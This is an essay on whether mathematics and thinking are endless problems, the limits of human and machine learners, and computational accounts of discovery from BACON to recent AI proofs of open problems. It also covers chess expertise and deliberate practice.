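Kaarel calls a problem finite if somebody could finish it or come close. Examples include proving a typical conjecture, building a particular house and working out special relativity. In an infinite problem, more always remains to be done than anyone has done so far. Kaarel's main example is mathematics, and others include physics, writing novels and cooking mushroom pies.

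Kaarel weights each piece of progress by its importance instead of counting theorems, because infinitely many trivial theorems will always remain. A problem is infinite only if these weights add up to infinity, so a series of advances each half as important as the last would not qualify. Kaarel is therefore claiming that total progress in mathematics can grow without limit, not just that progress can continue forever.

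The answer depends heavily on how much each new problem counts. One comment under *An Advent of Thought* imagines an endless series of puzzles, each as novel as the last, that earn 1/2 a point, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first seven puzzles earn more than 99% of the points, so someone who solves them has almost nothing left to gain in score, but still has endlessly many new puzzles to understand.

Kaarel relies on mathematicians' intuitive sense of importance and admits to giving little justification for the claim that mathematics is infinite by that standard. Aaronson's suggestion that the first hundred busy beaver values encode a huge portion of interesting mathematics is some reason to doubt the claim.

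### From mathematics to thinking

Kaarel also claims that if a problem is infinite, so is the question of how to work on it. In mathematics, this is plausible because discoveries are also tools. For example, mathematicians study vector spaces and also use them to prove theorems about other things. So if there are always more important concepts to find, mathematicians can always find new tools to think with.

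The argument is circular. If there is no end to learning how to do mathematics, there is no end to learning how to think. Ways of thinking are a kind of technology, so technology has no end either. Technology depends on mathematics and resembles it, so if technology is endless, mathematics is too. If each step is right, either all three are endless or none of them is, but the argument doesn't establish which.

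Some endless tasks have a simple method. If you had to press a button every morning forever, you would never finish, but you would soon know everything about how to do it. Kaarel excludes this case because it involves almost nothing new.

Proof search is a harder case. A program can go through all strings of symbols in order, checking whether each is a valid proof, and eventually prove every provable theorem without changing its method. Kaarel replies that nobody would call this program intelligent, and that we should ask how quickly a system can prove things. That standard is reasonable, but it changes the claim. Ways of thinking can now improve forever only if there are always substantial time savings left to find, and an endless supply of theorems does not guarantee that.

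Kaarel concludes that nobody will ever understand more than a vanishing fraction of how thinking works. This would not make the effort pointless, since every new theorem is also a vanishing fraction of mathematics. Because the universe may allow only a finite amount of computation, Kaarel also offers a weaker version, in which important things will always remain beyond what anyone in this universe can work out. In the introduction to *An Advent of Thought*, Kaarel reports typically being at least 85% confident in each claim, but admits that the claims are largely right or wrong together.

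### A short algorithm that learns everything else

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in a comment under Kaarel's notes. He accepts that there are endlessly many concepts to learn and strategies for thinking about them, and further strategies for choosing among those strategies. But he thinks that a short learning algorithm can find them all, and that the human genome builds one into the brain. He doubts that any mathematics is permanently beyond people, except for mundane reasons such as having too few neurons.

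Such an algorithm has settings, and Byrnes argues that their exact values hardly matter. Someone who has seen A, B and C in that order ten times will expect C the next time A and B appear. The settings determine whether two times would be enough, and what the learner expects if C followed 72 times but then failed to appear twice. The best settings depend on how regular the environment is and how serious mistakes are, but a wide range will work.

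Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that became far better than any human at board games by playing against itself. Nobody found its ideal settings. Byrnes says that if those settings had let it reach the same level in 20 million games instead of 40 million, they would have saved only about 12 hours of training.

Kaarel agrees that building an artificial newborn is a finite problem, but disagrees that a newborn's learning algorithm would explain much about human learning. People do much of their learning through language, for instance, which they first have to learn. Knowing the algorithm might be like knowing the laws of physics without knowing how stars form. Even a cube has properties that are not obvious from its description. For example, its 24 rotations correspond exactly to the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals.

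These views are largely compatible, because a fixed rule can lead to methods that keep changing. People have changed little biologically in the past 40,000 years, but in that time they have acquired writing, algebra and controlled experiments. The inborn rule did not have to change for this to happen, as Byrnes would expect, and much of the improvement was in the methods of thinking people learned, which fits what Kaarel would expect.

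The remaining disagreement is about how much better the rule itself could be. Suppose one new rule halves the number of practice games a learner needs, and another reduces that number to its square root.

| Games needed with the present rule | With the rule that halves them | With the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 100 million | 50 million | 10,000 |
| 1 trillion | 500 billion | 1 million |

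Byrnes is right that the best possible improvement hardly matters if it is like halving, but if it is more like the square root, a learner with the present rule falls further behind as tasks get harder. The AlphaZero example compares settings of a single algorithm, so it is not evidence about what a different algorithm could do. A learner might also discover the faster method for itself, as people did with algebra, which would make it harder to distinguish the rule from what the learner has learned.

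### Universal explainers and universal learners

Byrnes's confidence that no mathematics is beyond us resembles the physicist David Deutsch's view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. Any general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. If a more powerful mind is also running a program, its only advantages over us can be speed and memory, and machines can give us more of both. On this view, no mind could exceed ours in the way ours exceeds a chimpanzee's.

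The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from running a program to understanding what it does. With enough paper, a clerk could carry out every step of a program that solves physics problems and still learn no physics. The argument also requires that people can turn any such calculation into an explanation they understand, which does not follow from the theory of computation.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) considers a different kind of universality, a level of ability at which a learner can improve itself without limit. Even if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, both they and the machine might fall short of this level.

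Much of the case against universality comes from learners that got stuck. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which Hall thinks came closest to open-ended learning, made impressive progress at first and then stalled. There is also a theoretical argument that a system has to make strong assumptions about what it will encounter in order to learn quickly, and the stronger those assumptions are, the fewer things it can learn well.

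Hall replies that evolution faced the same problem as AM. As organisms became more complex, the number of possible changes grew, so evolution should have got stuck at single-celled life. Since it did not, there must be some way of keeping the search manageable. Hall thinks AI researchers might be able to copy it.

Hall finds science the most persuasive example. A scientist may never give up unsuitable assumptions, but a community can try many assumptions and keep those that fit some part of the world. Alfred Wegener, for instance, proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Hall concludes that the scientific community is universal, even if the average person falls just short, and that a machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to form such a community.

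This is a good answer to the argument about assumptions, but much weaker evidence of growth without limit. Hall observes no upper bound on what science can learn, but a process that will stop in a thousand years looks the same today as one that never will. Bloom and colleagues also show that part of science's growth has come from adding researchers.

AM and Eurisko were only two designs, so their failures are no more conclusive. Hall also wrote when research on programs that write programs had largely disappeared, but AI systems now help write their successors' code.

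### Ideas that human minds may never reach

*Human intelligence* (Boudry, 2019) discusses several "mysterians", philosophers who think that certain ideas are closed to us. The linguist Noam Chomsky uses "mysteries" for questions that people may never be able to answer. The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that every mind suffers from "cognitive closure" towards some problems. He thinks that people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, just as a dog will never understand prime numbers, although he is convinced that there is a natural explanation.

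The main argument for a limit on human understanding is evolutionary. Natural selection shaped our brains to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be surprising if we could also understand everything else. Boudry answers that people discovered evolution even though their brains did not evolve for that purpose. He imagines aliens who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and found people without writing, mathematics or scientific instruments. The aliens might well have concluded that these people would never find out about bacteria or the curvature of space.

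They would have been wrong because they considered only the unaided brain. Instruments detect what our senses miss, notation lets us work with ideas we could not hold in our heads, and collaboration lets a group understand more than any of its members. Scientists can build a mathematical model of the climate, for example, even though none of them can picture all its processes at once. Boudry therefore thinks McGinn has to explain why no combination of such aids could solve the problem of consciousness, which McGinn has not done.

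Boudry and his colleague Michael Vlerick also point out that "closed" can mean two things. People might never find the correct theory, or they might find it and be unable to make sense of it. Quantum mechanics may be an example of the second kind. It makes extremely accurate predictions and has practical applications, but the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Failing to make sense of a theory doesn't necessarily limit what we can do, since engineers can use a theory they don't understand.

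The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Boudry quotes, objects to the comparison with other animals. A dog cannot understand the question of whether there is a largest prime, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness and gradually refine the question. This is a fair reply to McGinn because his example is a question we can already ask.

In the discussion of Kaarel's notes, a commenter called TAG argues against Byrnes that more data and better settings would not help a learner with questions it cannot ask or hypotheses it cannot form. A chimpanzee would never come up with general relativity, however much evidence you showed it. If people had a similar gap, they would not notice it, just as they do not notice the blind spot in each eye. TAG adds that even Solomonoff induction would miss any hypothesis that no program can express.

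Boudry accepts that such gaps may exist, but says we can say nothing about them and thinks it arrogant to presume that some will remain forever. It would be equally rash to presume that none will, as Deutsch's view requires. Our past successes are weak evidence here, because the record contains only the ideas that people managed to have.

Boudry also mentions an outcome between these extremes, in which each advance takes more effort than the last but no problem is completely out of reach. Growth in human understanding could then slow almost to a halt even if Deutsch is right.

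### Changing purposes and languages

A mind might also stop improving because of its goals. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that intelligence can keep developing only if it can change its own purposes and the language it reasons in.

In their model, a purpose determines which observations are relevant. A weather forecaster, for example, uses air pressure and ignores football scores. They assume that more experience never lowers the best performance possible with that experience, and that this performance has an upper bound. It therefore levels off as experience accumulates.

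The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. That assumption must hold if only finitely many observations could ever be relevant. Otherwise, whether it holds depends on what is measured. The share of correct forecasts cannot exceed 100%, but the number of theorems a mathematician has proved can keep rising forever. The model also assumes that the learner makes perfect use of its experience, but real thinkers do not. A mathematician, for example, can prove a new theorem from old axioms without any new observations.

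Even with both assumptions, performance may level off below the ceiling. Hegelich and colleagues say that a learner who keeps gaining experience will always get as close to the ceiling as one likes, but this does not follow. A chess player who studies only openings may keep learning more about them and still level off far below the best possible play.

A mind that has reached its ceiling could adopt a new purpose, but it cannot keep improving forever by recombining old ones. Two basic purposes divide observations into four groups: those relevant to both, to only the first, to only the second, and to neither. Any purpose defined from these two with "and", "or" and "not" covers some selection of the four groups. Since the first purpose already covers at least one group, later purposes can add new observations at most three times. To go further, the mind needs concepts it could not express before.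 Hegelich and colleagues borrow the example of monkeys that can physically strike stones together but cannot recognise the value of making fire.

They look for an endless source of new concepts in Gödel's undecidable statements. Suppose a system trying to prove a statement *x* shows that *x* is true exactly when *b* and *c* are both true, and then proves *c*. Now *x* is true exactly when *b* is, so if the theory cannot settle *x*, it cannot settle *b* either. The system can therefore add either *b* or its negation as a new axiom without causing a contradiction. The extended theory has undecidable statements of its own, so the system can do this again.

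By contrast, the "Gödel machine" designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful, so it misses any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Hegelich and colleagues want a system that risks making such changes without proof. But no general method can determine whether *b* is undecidable or just not yet proved. If *b* is provable in the theory, adding its negation would make the theory contradictory, and adding *b* would only make some proofs shorter.

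The proof guarantees that there are always at least two ways to continue, but it does not show that the system will choose well. If *b* is a statement about whole numbers, only one of the two choices is true, even when both are free of contradiction. Hegelich and colleagues assume that the system always finds and selects an extension that settles something new. They also do not prove that new axioms lead to useful new purposes. Their argument therefore leaves open how to choose the right extension, the problem that Turing and Feferman encountered.

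They also claim that no system with a fixed description, fixed rules and a fixed starting point can generate a history that contains irreducibly new information. This is true of a computer that receives no input, because anyone who has its program and knows how many steps it has run can reproduce its exact state. If the program is 1,000 bits long and has run for a trillion steps, the state has a Kolmogorov complexity of not much more than 1,040 bits, because the number of steps takes about 40 bits to write down.

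But a closed system can become far more capable while its complexity hardly changes. For example, a short program can play perfect chess if it has enough time.

Hegelich and colleagues say that combining a finite number of such systems does not remove the limit, and that lasting external memory is also necessary. Memory can preserve new information, but a mind must first get that information, and most minds get much of it by observing the world. Observation can also make a mind more complex, which is how Byrnes's short learning algorithm can be compatible with Legg's proof that powerful predictors must be complex. Someone who has read a library is a far more complex predictor than a newborn, even if both have the same inborn learning rule.

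## Can discovery be explained as computation?

Byrnes believes a short learning algorithm can find every concept people need. If he is right, somebody should be able to write a procedure that makes discoveries, which researchers have been trying to do since the 1950s.

A computational explanation of a discovery must specify what information the discoverer started with, how they represented it, and which steps led to the result. It must also make predictions that could fail. Blanco-Pérez (2018), in *The Logic of Creativity*, compares this kind of explanation with physics, which explains motion by applying laws to objects. A similar explanation of creativity would apply "mental laws" to thoughts and ideally retrace every step a mind took to reach a new idea.

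Blanco-Pérez mentions the chemist August Kekulé, who said that a dream had led him to the ring structure of benzene. To explain this discovery, we would have to identify which structures Kekulé had been considering, what turned a chain of atoms into a ring, and which wrong answers he was likely to try first. It is not enough to say that his unconscious mind combined some ideas, because that fits every discovery equally well.

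The predictions also distinguish a theory of how people do something from a machine that merely does it. A computer and a schoolchild can both work out that 23 × 47 is 1,081, but the computer uses binary numbers, while the child multiplies digit by digit and carries. A theory of the child should predict that some children will forget to carry the 2 and answer 1,061, an error no theory of the computer would predict.

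Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that genius, which he believed existed only in fine art, follows no rule that anyone could state. A genius produces original works that become models for others, but cannot explain where the ideas came from or teach anyone else to have them. Kant thought Isaac Newton could have shown others every step of his physics, and that a great scientist differs from a diligent student only in degree. His view is therefore no objection to a computational account of science.

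Even in art, people may follow rules they cannot state, just as they recognise faces without being able to say how. But programmers have to state their rules and, as Cope points out in *Virtual Genius*, give the computer explicit criteria for success, so nobody can program genius without first defining it.

### Discovery as heuristic search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, thought that discovery was ordinary problem solving. On their account, a problem consists of a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted moves, which define a space of possibilities. People cannot examine the whole space, so they use rules of thumb to decide where to look first, a method called heuristic search. The rules can fail, but they usually save far more work than they add.

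Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations at random will need about 50 billion billion attempts. If each dial clicks faintly at the correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and will need about 500.

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs by working backwards from the theorem. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's work on the logical foundations of mathematics, and one of its proofs was more elegant than theirs.

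This showed that a machine could find proofs, but not that people find them in the same way. To test whether they do, Newell and Simon asked volunteers to think aloud as they solved logic problems, and compared the transcripts line by line with the steps of another program, the General Problem Solver. Many steps matched. Some did not, which in one respect counts in the theory's favour, because it shows that the theory could have been wrong.

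### How BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law

In the late 1970s Pat Langley, who worked with Simon, wrote a program called BACON that looks for laws in tables of numbers. It uses three main rules:

- If a quantity is constant, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.

Here are three planets, each with its distance from the Sun (*D*) in multiples of Earth's distance and the time it takes to orbit (*P*) in years.

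| | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.387 | 1 | 5.2 |
| *P* | 0.241 | 1 | 11.86 |
| *D*/*P* | 1.606 | 1 | 0.438 |
| *D*²/*P* | 0.621 | 1 | 2.280 |
| *D*³/*P*² | 0.998 | 1 | 1.000 |

Distance *D* and period *P* rise together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant apart from rounding. This is the law that Johannes Kepler found in 1618. Earth and Jupiter alone would be weak evidence for it, because some power of the distance will always fit two planets, so the test is whether the law also fits Mercury.

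David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that the programmers had already done the hard part. BACON received a short table containing only the two relevant quantities. Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare, and he spent years on ideas that led nowhere, such as fitting the planets' orbits around the five regular solids. Chalmers and his colleagues doubted that he would have needed nearly as long if someone had given him the table.

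In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what the numbers meant. Four found Kepler's law, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. So the program is a reasonable model of how people find a formula in a table. But if more than a quarter of the participants could do it in one laboratory session, finding the formula cannot have been what made Kepler's discovery difficult.

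Simon and his colleagues never claimed that BACON covered all of science. They wrote other programs for other parts, including KEKADA, which chooses experiments and follows up surprising results. They used KEKADA to model how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the way the body makes urea. No scientist does everything alone, either. Kepler took the idea that planets circle the Sun from Copernicus, and most of his measurements from the astronomer Tycho Brahe.

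This is a fair defence of BACON, but it doesn't answer the main objection. If the table had listed ten properties of each planet, the program could have tested all 45 pairs in moments. Somebody would still have had to think of "distance from the Sun" as a property, which is unlikely to occur to anyone who believes the Sun circles the Earth.

### Three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), offers a way to say what BACON lacked. She distinguishes three kinds of creativity:

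- **Combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or theory, such as a new opening in chess.
- **Transformational** creativity changes the rules of the style or theory, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

When nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, they could describe geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180°. The program BACON, by contrast, only explores a fixed set of possible laws. It can find any law made of simple products and ratios, but it could never propose that the planets move as they do because the Sun attracts them.

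Programs can change their own rules, but they need other rules to do so. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins showed in 2006 that transforming one space of ideas can be described as exploring a larger space of rule sets. Whether a discovery counts as transformational therefore depends on which rules we treat as fixed. Boden's third kind does not rule out a computational explanation, but the larger space is usually much harder to search, and a program may have few clues about where to look.

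### Blind variation and selective retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought works like natural selection. A thinker produces many ideas, then keeps the good ones. Campbell called the variation "blind" because nobody can know in advance which ideas will succeed, but he did not mean that every idea is equally likely.

Dean Keith Simonton, who developed the theory, put blindness into a formula:

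creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Here *p* is how likely the thinker was at the outset to come up with the idea, *u* is how useful it proved, and *v* is how well the thinker knew its usefulness in advance. All three run from 0 to 1. A useful idea (*u* = 1) scores only 0.01 if *p* and *v* are both 0.9, but 0.72 if *p* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.2.

The formula makes part of the theory true by definition, since an idea that the thinker had every reason to expect to work cannot score well. The evidence on whether people's best ideas actually surprise them is disputed. Simonton found that Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* did not get steadily closer to the finished painting, which is what one would expect if Picasso was trying things out. Robert Weisberg replied that the overall composition is present in the earliest sketches and resembles Picasso's previous work.

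Other critics doubt the comparison with evolution. Robert Sternberg argued that experts use their knowledge to produce promising variants in the first place. Liane Gabora objected that natural selection operates on separate organisms that already exist, whereas a thinker often has just one vague idea and changes it by thinking about it.

The dispute with Newell and Simon is partly about how much knowledge narrows the search. If only five of the ten dials on the safe click, a thief can set those five in about 250 attempts but needs about 5 billion more to guess the rest. Similarly, a researcher's knowledge might rule out almost all of the possibilities and still leave a lot of trial and error.

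### What experiments on insight show

Psychologists have studied changes of representation directly, using puzzles that people tend to solve suddenly or not at all. *In Search of Insight* (1990), by Craig Kaplan and Simon, used a puzzle in which two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. People must work out whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. Most people try one arrangement after another, and one graduate student kept at it for 18 hours. No arrangement works, because a domino always covers one black square and one white one. The two missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain.

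Kaplan and Simon predicted that the puzzle would be easier if people noticed sooner that the squares come in pairs. They gave some participants a blank board and others a board with the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. The participants who saw the words solved the puzzle faster and needed fewer hints. Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a representation much as they search for a solution, and that a helpful cue narrows the search.

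Günther Knoblich and colleagues made similar predictions in 1999 for false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which people had to correct by moving one stick. IV = III + III is fairly easy, because one can turn IV into VI. III = III + III is harder, because people tend to assume that only the numerals can change, and the solution is to turn the plus into a second equals sign, giving III = III = III. In a 2005 study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, 82% of patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe solved the hardest equations of this kind, compared with 43% of healthy people. The study was small, but it suggests that the way a healthy brain narrows down the options can keep people from finding the solution.

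Removing a wrong assumption is not always enough to solve a problem. In the nine-dot problem, people have to join a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. In a 1981 study, Weisberg and Joseph Alba told participants that the lines had to go outside the square, and most failed anyway. The hint gave them a better representation of the problem, but they still had to search within it for a solution.

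These experiments meet the standard for a computational explanation better than any account of a famous discovery, because they predict who will get stuck and where. But the experimenters knew the right representation beforehand, and the puzzles usually take minutes to solve. Nobody has shown that Copernicus changed his picture of the heavens by the same process.

### AI results on open mathematical problems

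Mathematics is a good test of whether machines can discover things, because nobody can have given a program the answer to an unsolved problem. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve. Like FunSearch, it uses a language model to suggest changes to programs and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. This is a form of variation and selection, although the variation is far from blind.

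AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. Anyone can check the result by working through the algebra, and other researchers soon found a version that does not require complex numbers. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20%. But it works only where people can supply a test that scores every attempt.

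A year later, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was general-purpose, not built for mathematics. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI had earlier drawn criticism for overstating GPT-5's part in solving other Erdős problems.

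On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, selected from about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 230 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so most required more than finding one object with the right properties.

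### What has been checked

The best evidence that these proofs are correct comes from Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof is explicit. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms. Unlike a language model, it does not estimate what is plausible. Several independent versions of the kernel exist and are unlikely to share a bug. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the problem they wanted to solve.

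Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how proofs can fail without such checks. A sign error invalidated one argument and two papers that relied on it. OpenAI also had to repair 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

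Outside experts have worked through at least one of the major results, a claimed proof by OpenAI's model of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and says that all the function's "nontrivial" zeros have real part 1/2. The weaker form says that none has a real part above 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists found unexpected connections between old concepts in the proof, but no new concepts.

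On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof, after two tools had compared the statement with the standard one and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks agreed. He also checked a shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, which Anthropic researchers and Claude produced five days after the original. The November proof shows that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2, so it also confirms OpenAI's October statement that none has a real part above 7/8, though not OpenAI's argument for it.

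Other claims are less secure. OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the one in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. The October release also included a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. In late November that proof was still unchecked, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian account of a Financial Times report. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his own work but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

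### Have machines explained discovery?

The objection to BACON is much weaker against these systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that nearly all of the October results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. Nobody had prepared a table with the two relevant quantities for each problem. The model did learn its concepts from human mathematics, as every mathematician does.

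People still contributed to some of the results. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude supplied key steps he does not yet fully understand.

In Boden's terms, most of the results experts have examined look combinational or exploratory. Scientific American describes a result in group theory by OpenAI's Astra model whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". The mathematician Ana Caraiani, quoted by 72news.ru, considers the Riemann proof largely a triumph of human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. These cases are some evidence that today's systems are better at connecting concepts than at inventing them. But experts often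 can't recognise a new concept until others have used it, and most human proofs do not introduce one either.

Machines can make discoveries if discovery means finding and proving something important that nobody knew, and Kant's claim about genius does not rule this out. But that is still far from explaining how discovery works. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of its results, and nobody can yet list the representations and rules inside such a model as one can for BACON. Even the human-readable account of the Riemann proof, Rubinstein's 265-page draft, is unfinished and depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove.

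The results are also weak evidence about how people make discoveries. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, and OpenAI could give it thousands of problems at once. To show that a mathematician follows a similar procedure, a researcher would have to predict the mathematician's false starts and which hints help, as Kaplan and Simon did with the chessboard. Nobody has done this for a major discovery by a machine or a person.

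## Why do a few people achieve so much more than others?

People who make major discoveries may have a mental mechanism that others lack, or they may just have more of what everyone has, such as memory, curiosity and persistence. Improving ordinary abilities might never produce genius if it needs a special mechanism, but if ordinary abilities are enough, a mind with better ones should achieve more.

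### What chess masters remember

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, but they consider better ones. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after seeing it for a few seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested how well a master, a good amateur and a beginner remembered chess positions. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to set it up on an empty board. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters put the pieces on random squares, the master did no better than the others.

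Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks". A castled king behind its pawns might be one chunk. Short-term memory holds only about five chunks, however good the player is, but if each contains four or five pieces, a player can remember 20 or more. Chunks can also bring to mind moves that usually work in such positions, which would explain how masters find good moves without searching more than weaker players.

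Three players are too few to settle much, and the master was out of practice. In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), Gobet and Simon repeated the test on a computer with 26 players.

| Players | Pieces recalled, real positions | Pieces recalled, random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 masters | 92% | 19% |
| 9 experts | 57% | 14% |
| 12 good amateurs | 32% | 12% |

These masters used much larger chunks than the master in 1973, who could place only as many pieces at a time as his hand could hold. Gobet and Simon proposed that when a player sees a chunk often, it grows into a "template", a large pattern with slots for the details that vary from game to game.

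Stronger players' small advantage on random positions also turned out to be real. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) compared 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. An extra 400 rating points went with recalling about one more piece from a random position and about five more from a real game. This fits the theory, because a random position contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will notice more of them.

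Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar advantage among musicians and programmers. Across all fields, the correlation between expertise and memory for random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after they adjusted for weak results that may have gone unpublished.

The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks. Gobet and Simon estimate that learning one takes five to ten seconds, so learning them all would take only 70 to 140 hours. Since masters train for thousands of hours, they must spend most of that time on other things, such as refreshing what they have forgotten and learning which moves suit which patterns.

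Chunks explain what masters have learned, but not why only some people learn it. Gobet and Simon wrote in 1996 that chess players had shown no advantage in general mental ability. *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) pooled more studies and found that players outperform non-players on skills related to intelligence. Chess probably did not cause most of this difference, because *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) found little evidence that chess lessons improve children's general abilities. Instead, people with greater ability are probably more inclined to take up chess or keep playing it.

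### How much does practice explain?

In 1993 Anders Ericsson and two colleagues asked violinists how much they had practised at each age. By age 20, the best had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600. Ericsson argued that differences in "deliberate practice", structured work designed to improve performance, could largely explain why some people become experts, without invoking innate talent. The writer Malcolm Gladwell turned the finding into a "10,000-hour rule", although 10,000 was only the average for one group.

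Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined the results of 88 studies with 11,135 participants.

| Field | Participants | Correlation of practice with performance | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Music | 1,259 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Sports | 2,633 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Education | 5,631 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Professions | 321 | 0.05 | less than 1% |

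Across all fields, 12% of the variation in performance went along with variation in practice. This figure, the share of variance explained, is the square of the correlation. Macnamara and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2018) amended the paper, and Ericsson and Harwell give the overall share as 14%.

These figures don't measure how necessary practice is. If every member of an orchestra had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, yet none could have joined without it. The figures also don't show that practice causes all the improvement that goes with it. As the psychologist Robert Sternberg pointed out, people tend to give up things they do badly, so long hours of practice may partly be a sign of ability. But people also remember their past practice poorly, and such errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is.

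Ericsson's main objection was to what his critics counted as practice. Ericsson (2016) reserved the term "deliberate practice" for individual training on tasks that a teacher has selected, with a clear goal and immediate feedback. He complained that *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016) counted almost any activity related to a sport, including competitions and watching games on television. In 2019 Ericsson and Harwell went back to the 2014 analysis and removed the results that did not meet their criteria. In the remaining results, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for unreliable measurements.

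Macnamara and her colleagues replied in *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016) that Ericsson's criticism contained errors and contradictions. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald added in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020) that his definition of deliberate practice has changed over the years, which makes his theory hard to test.

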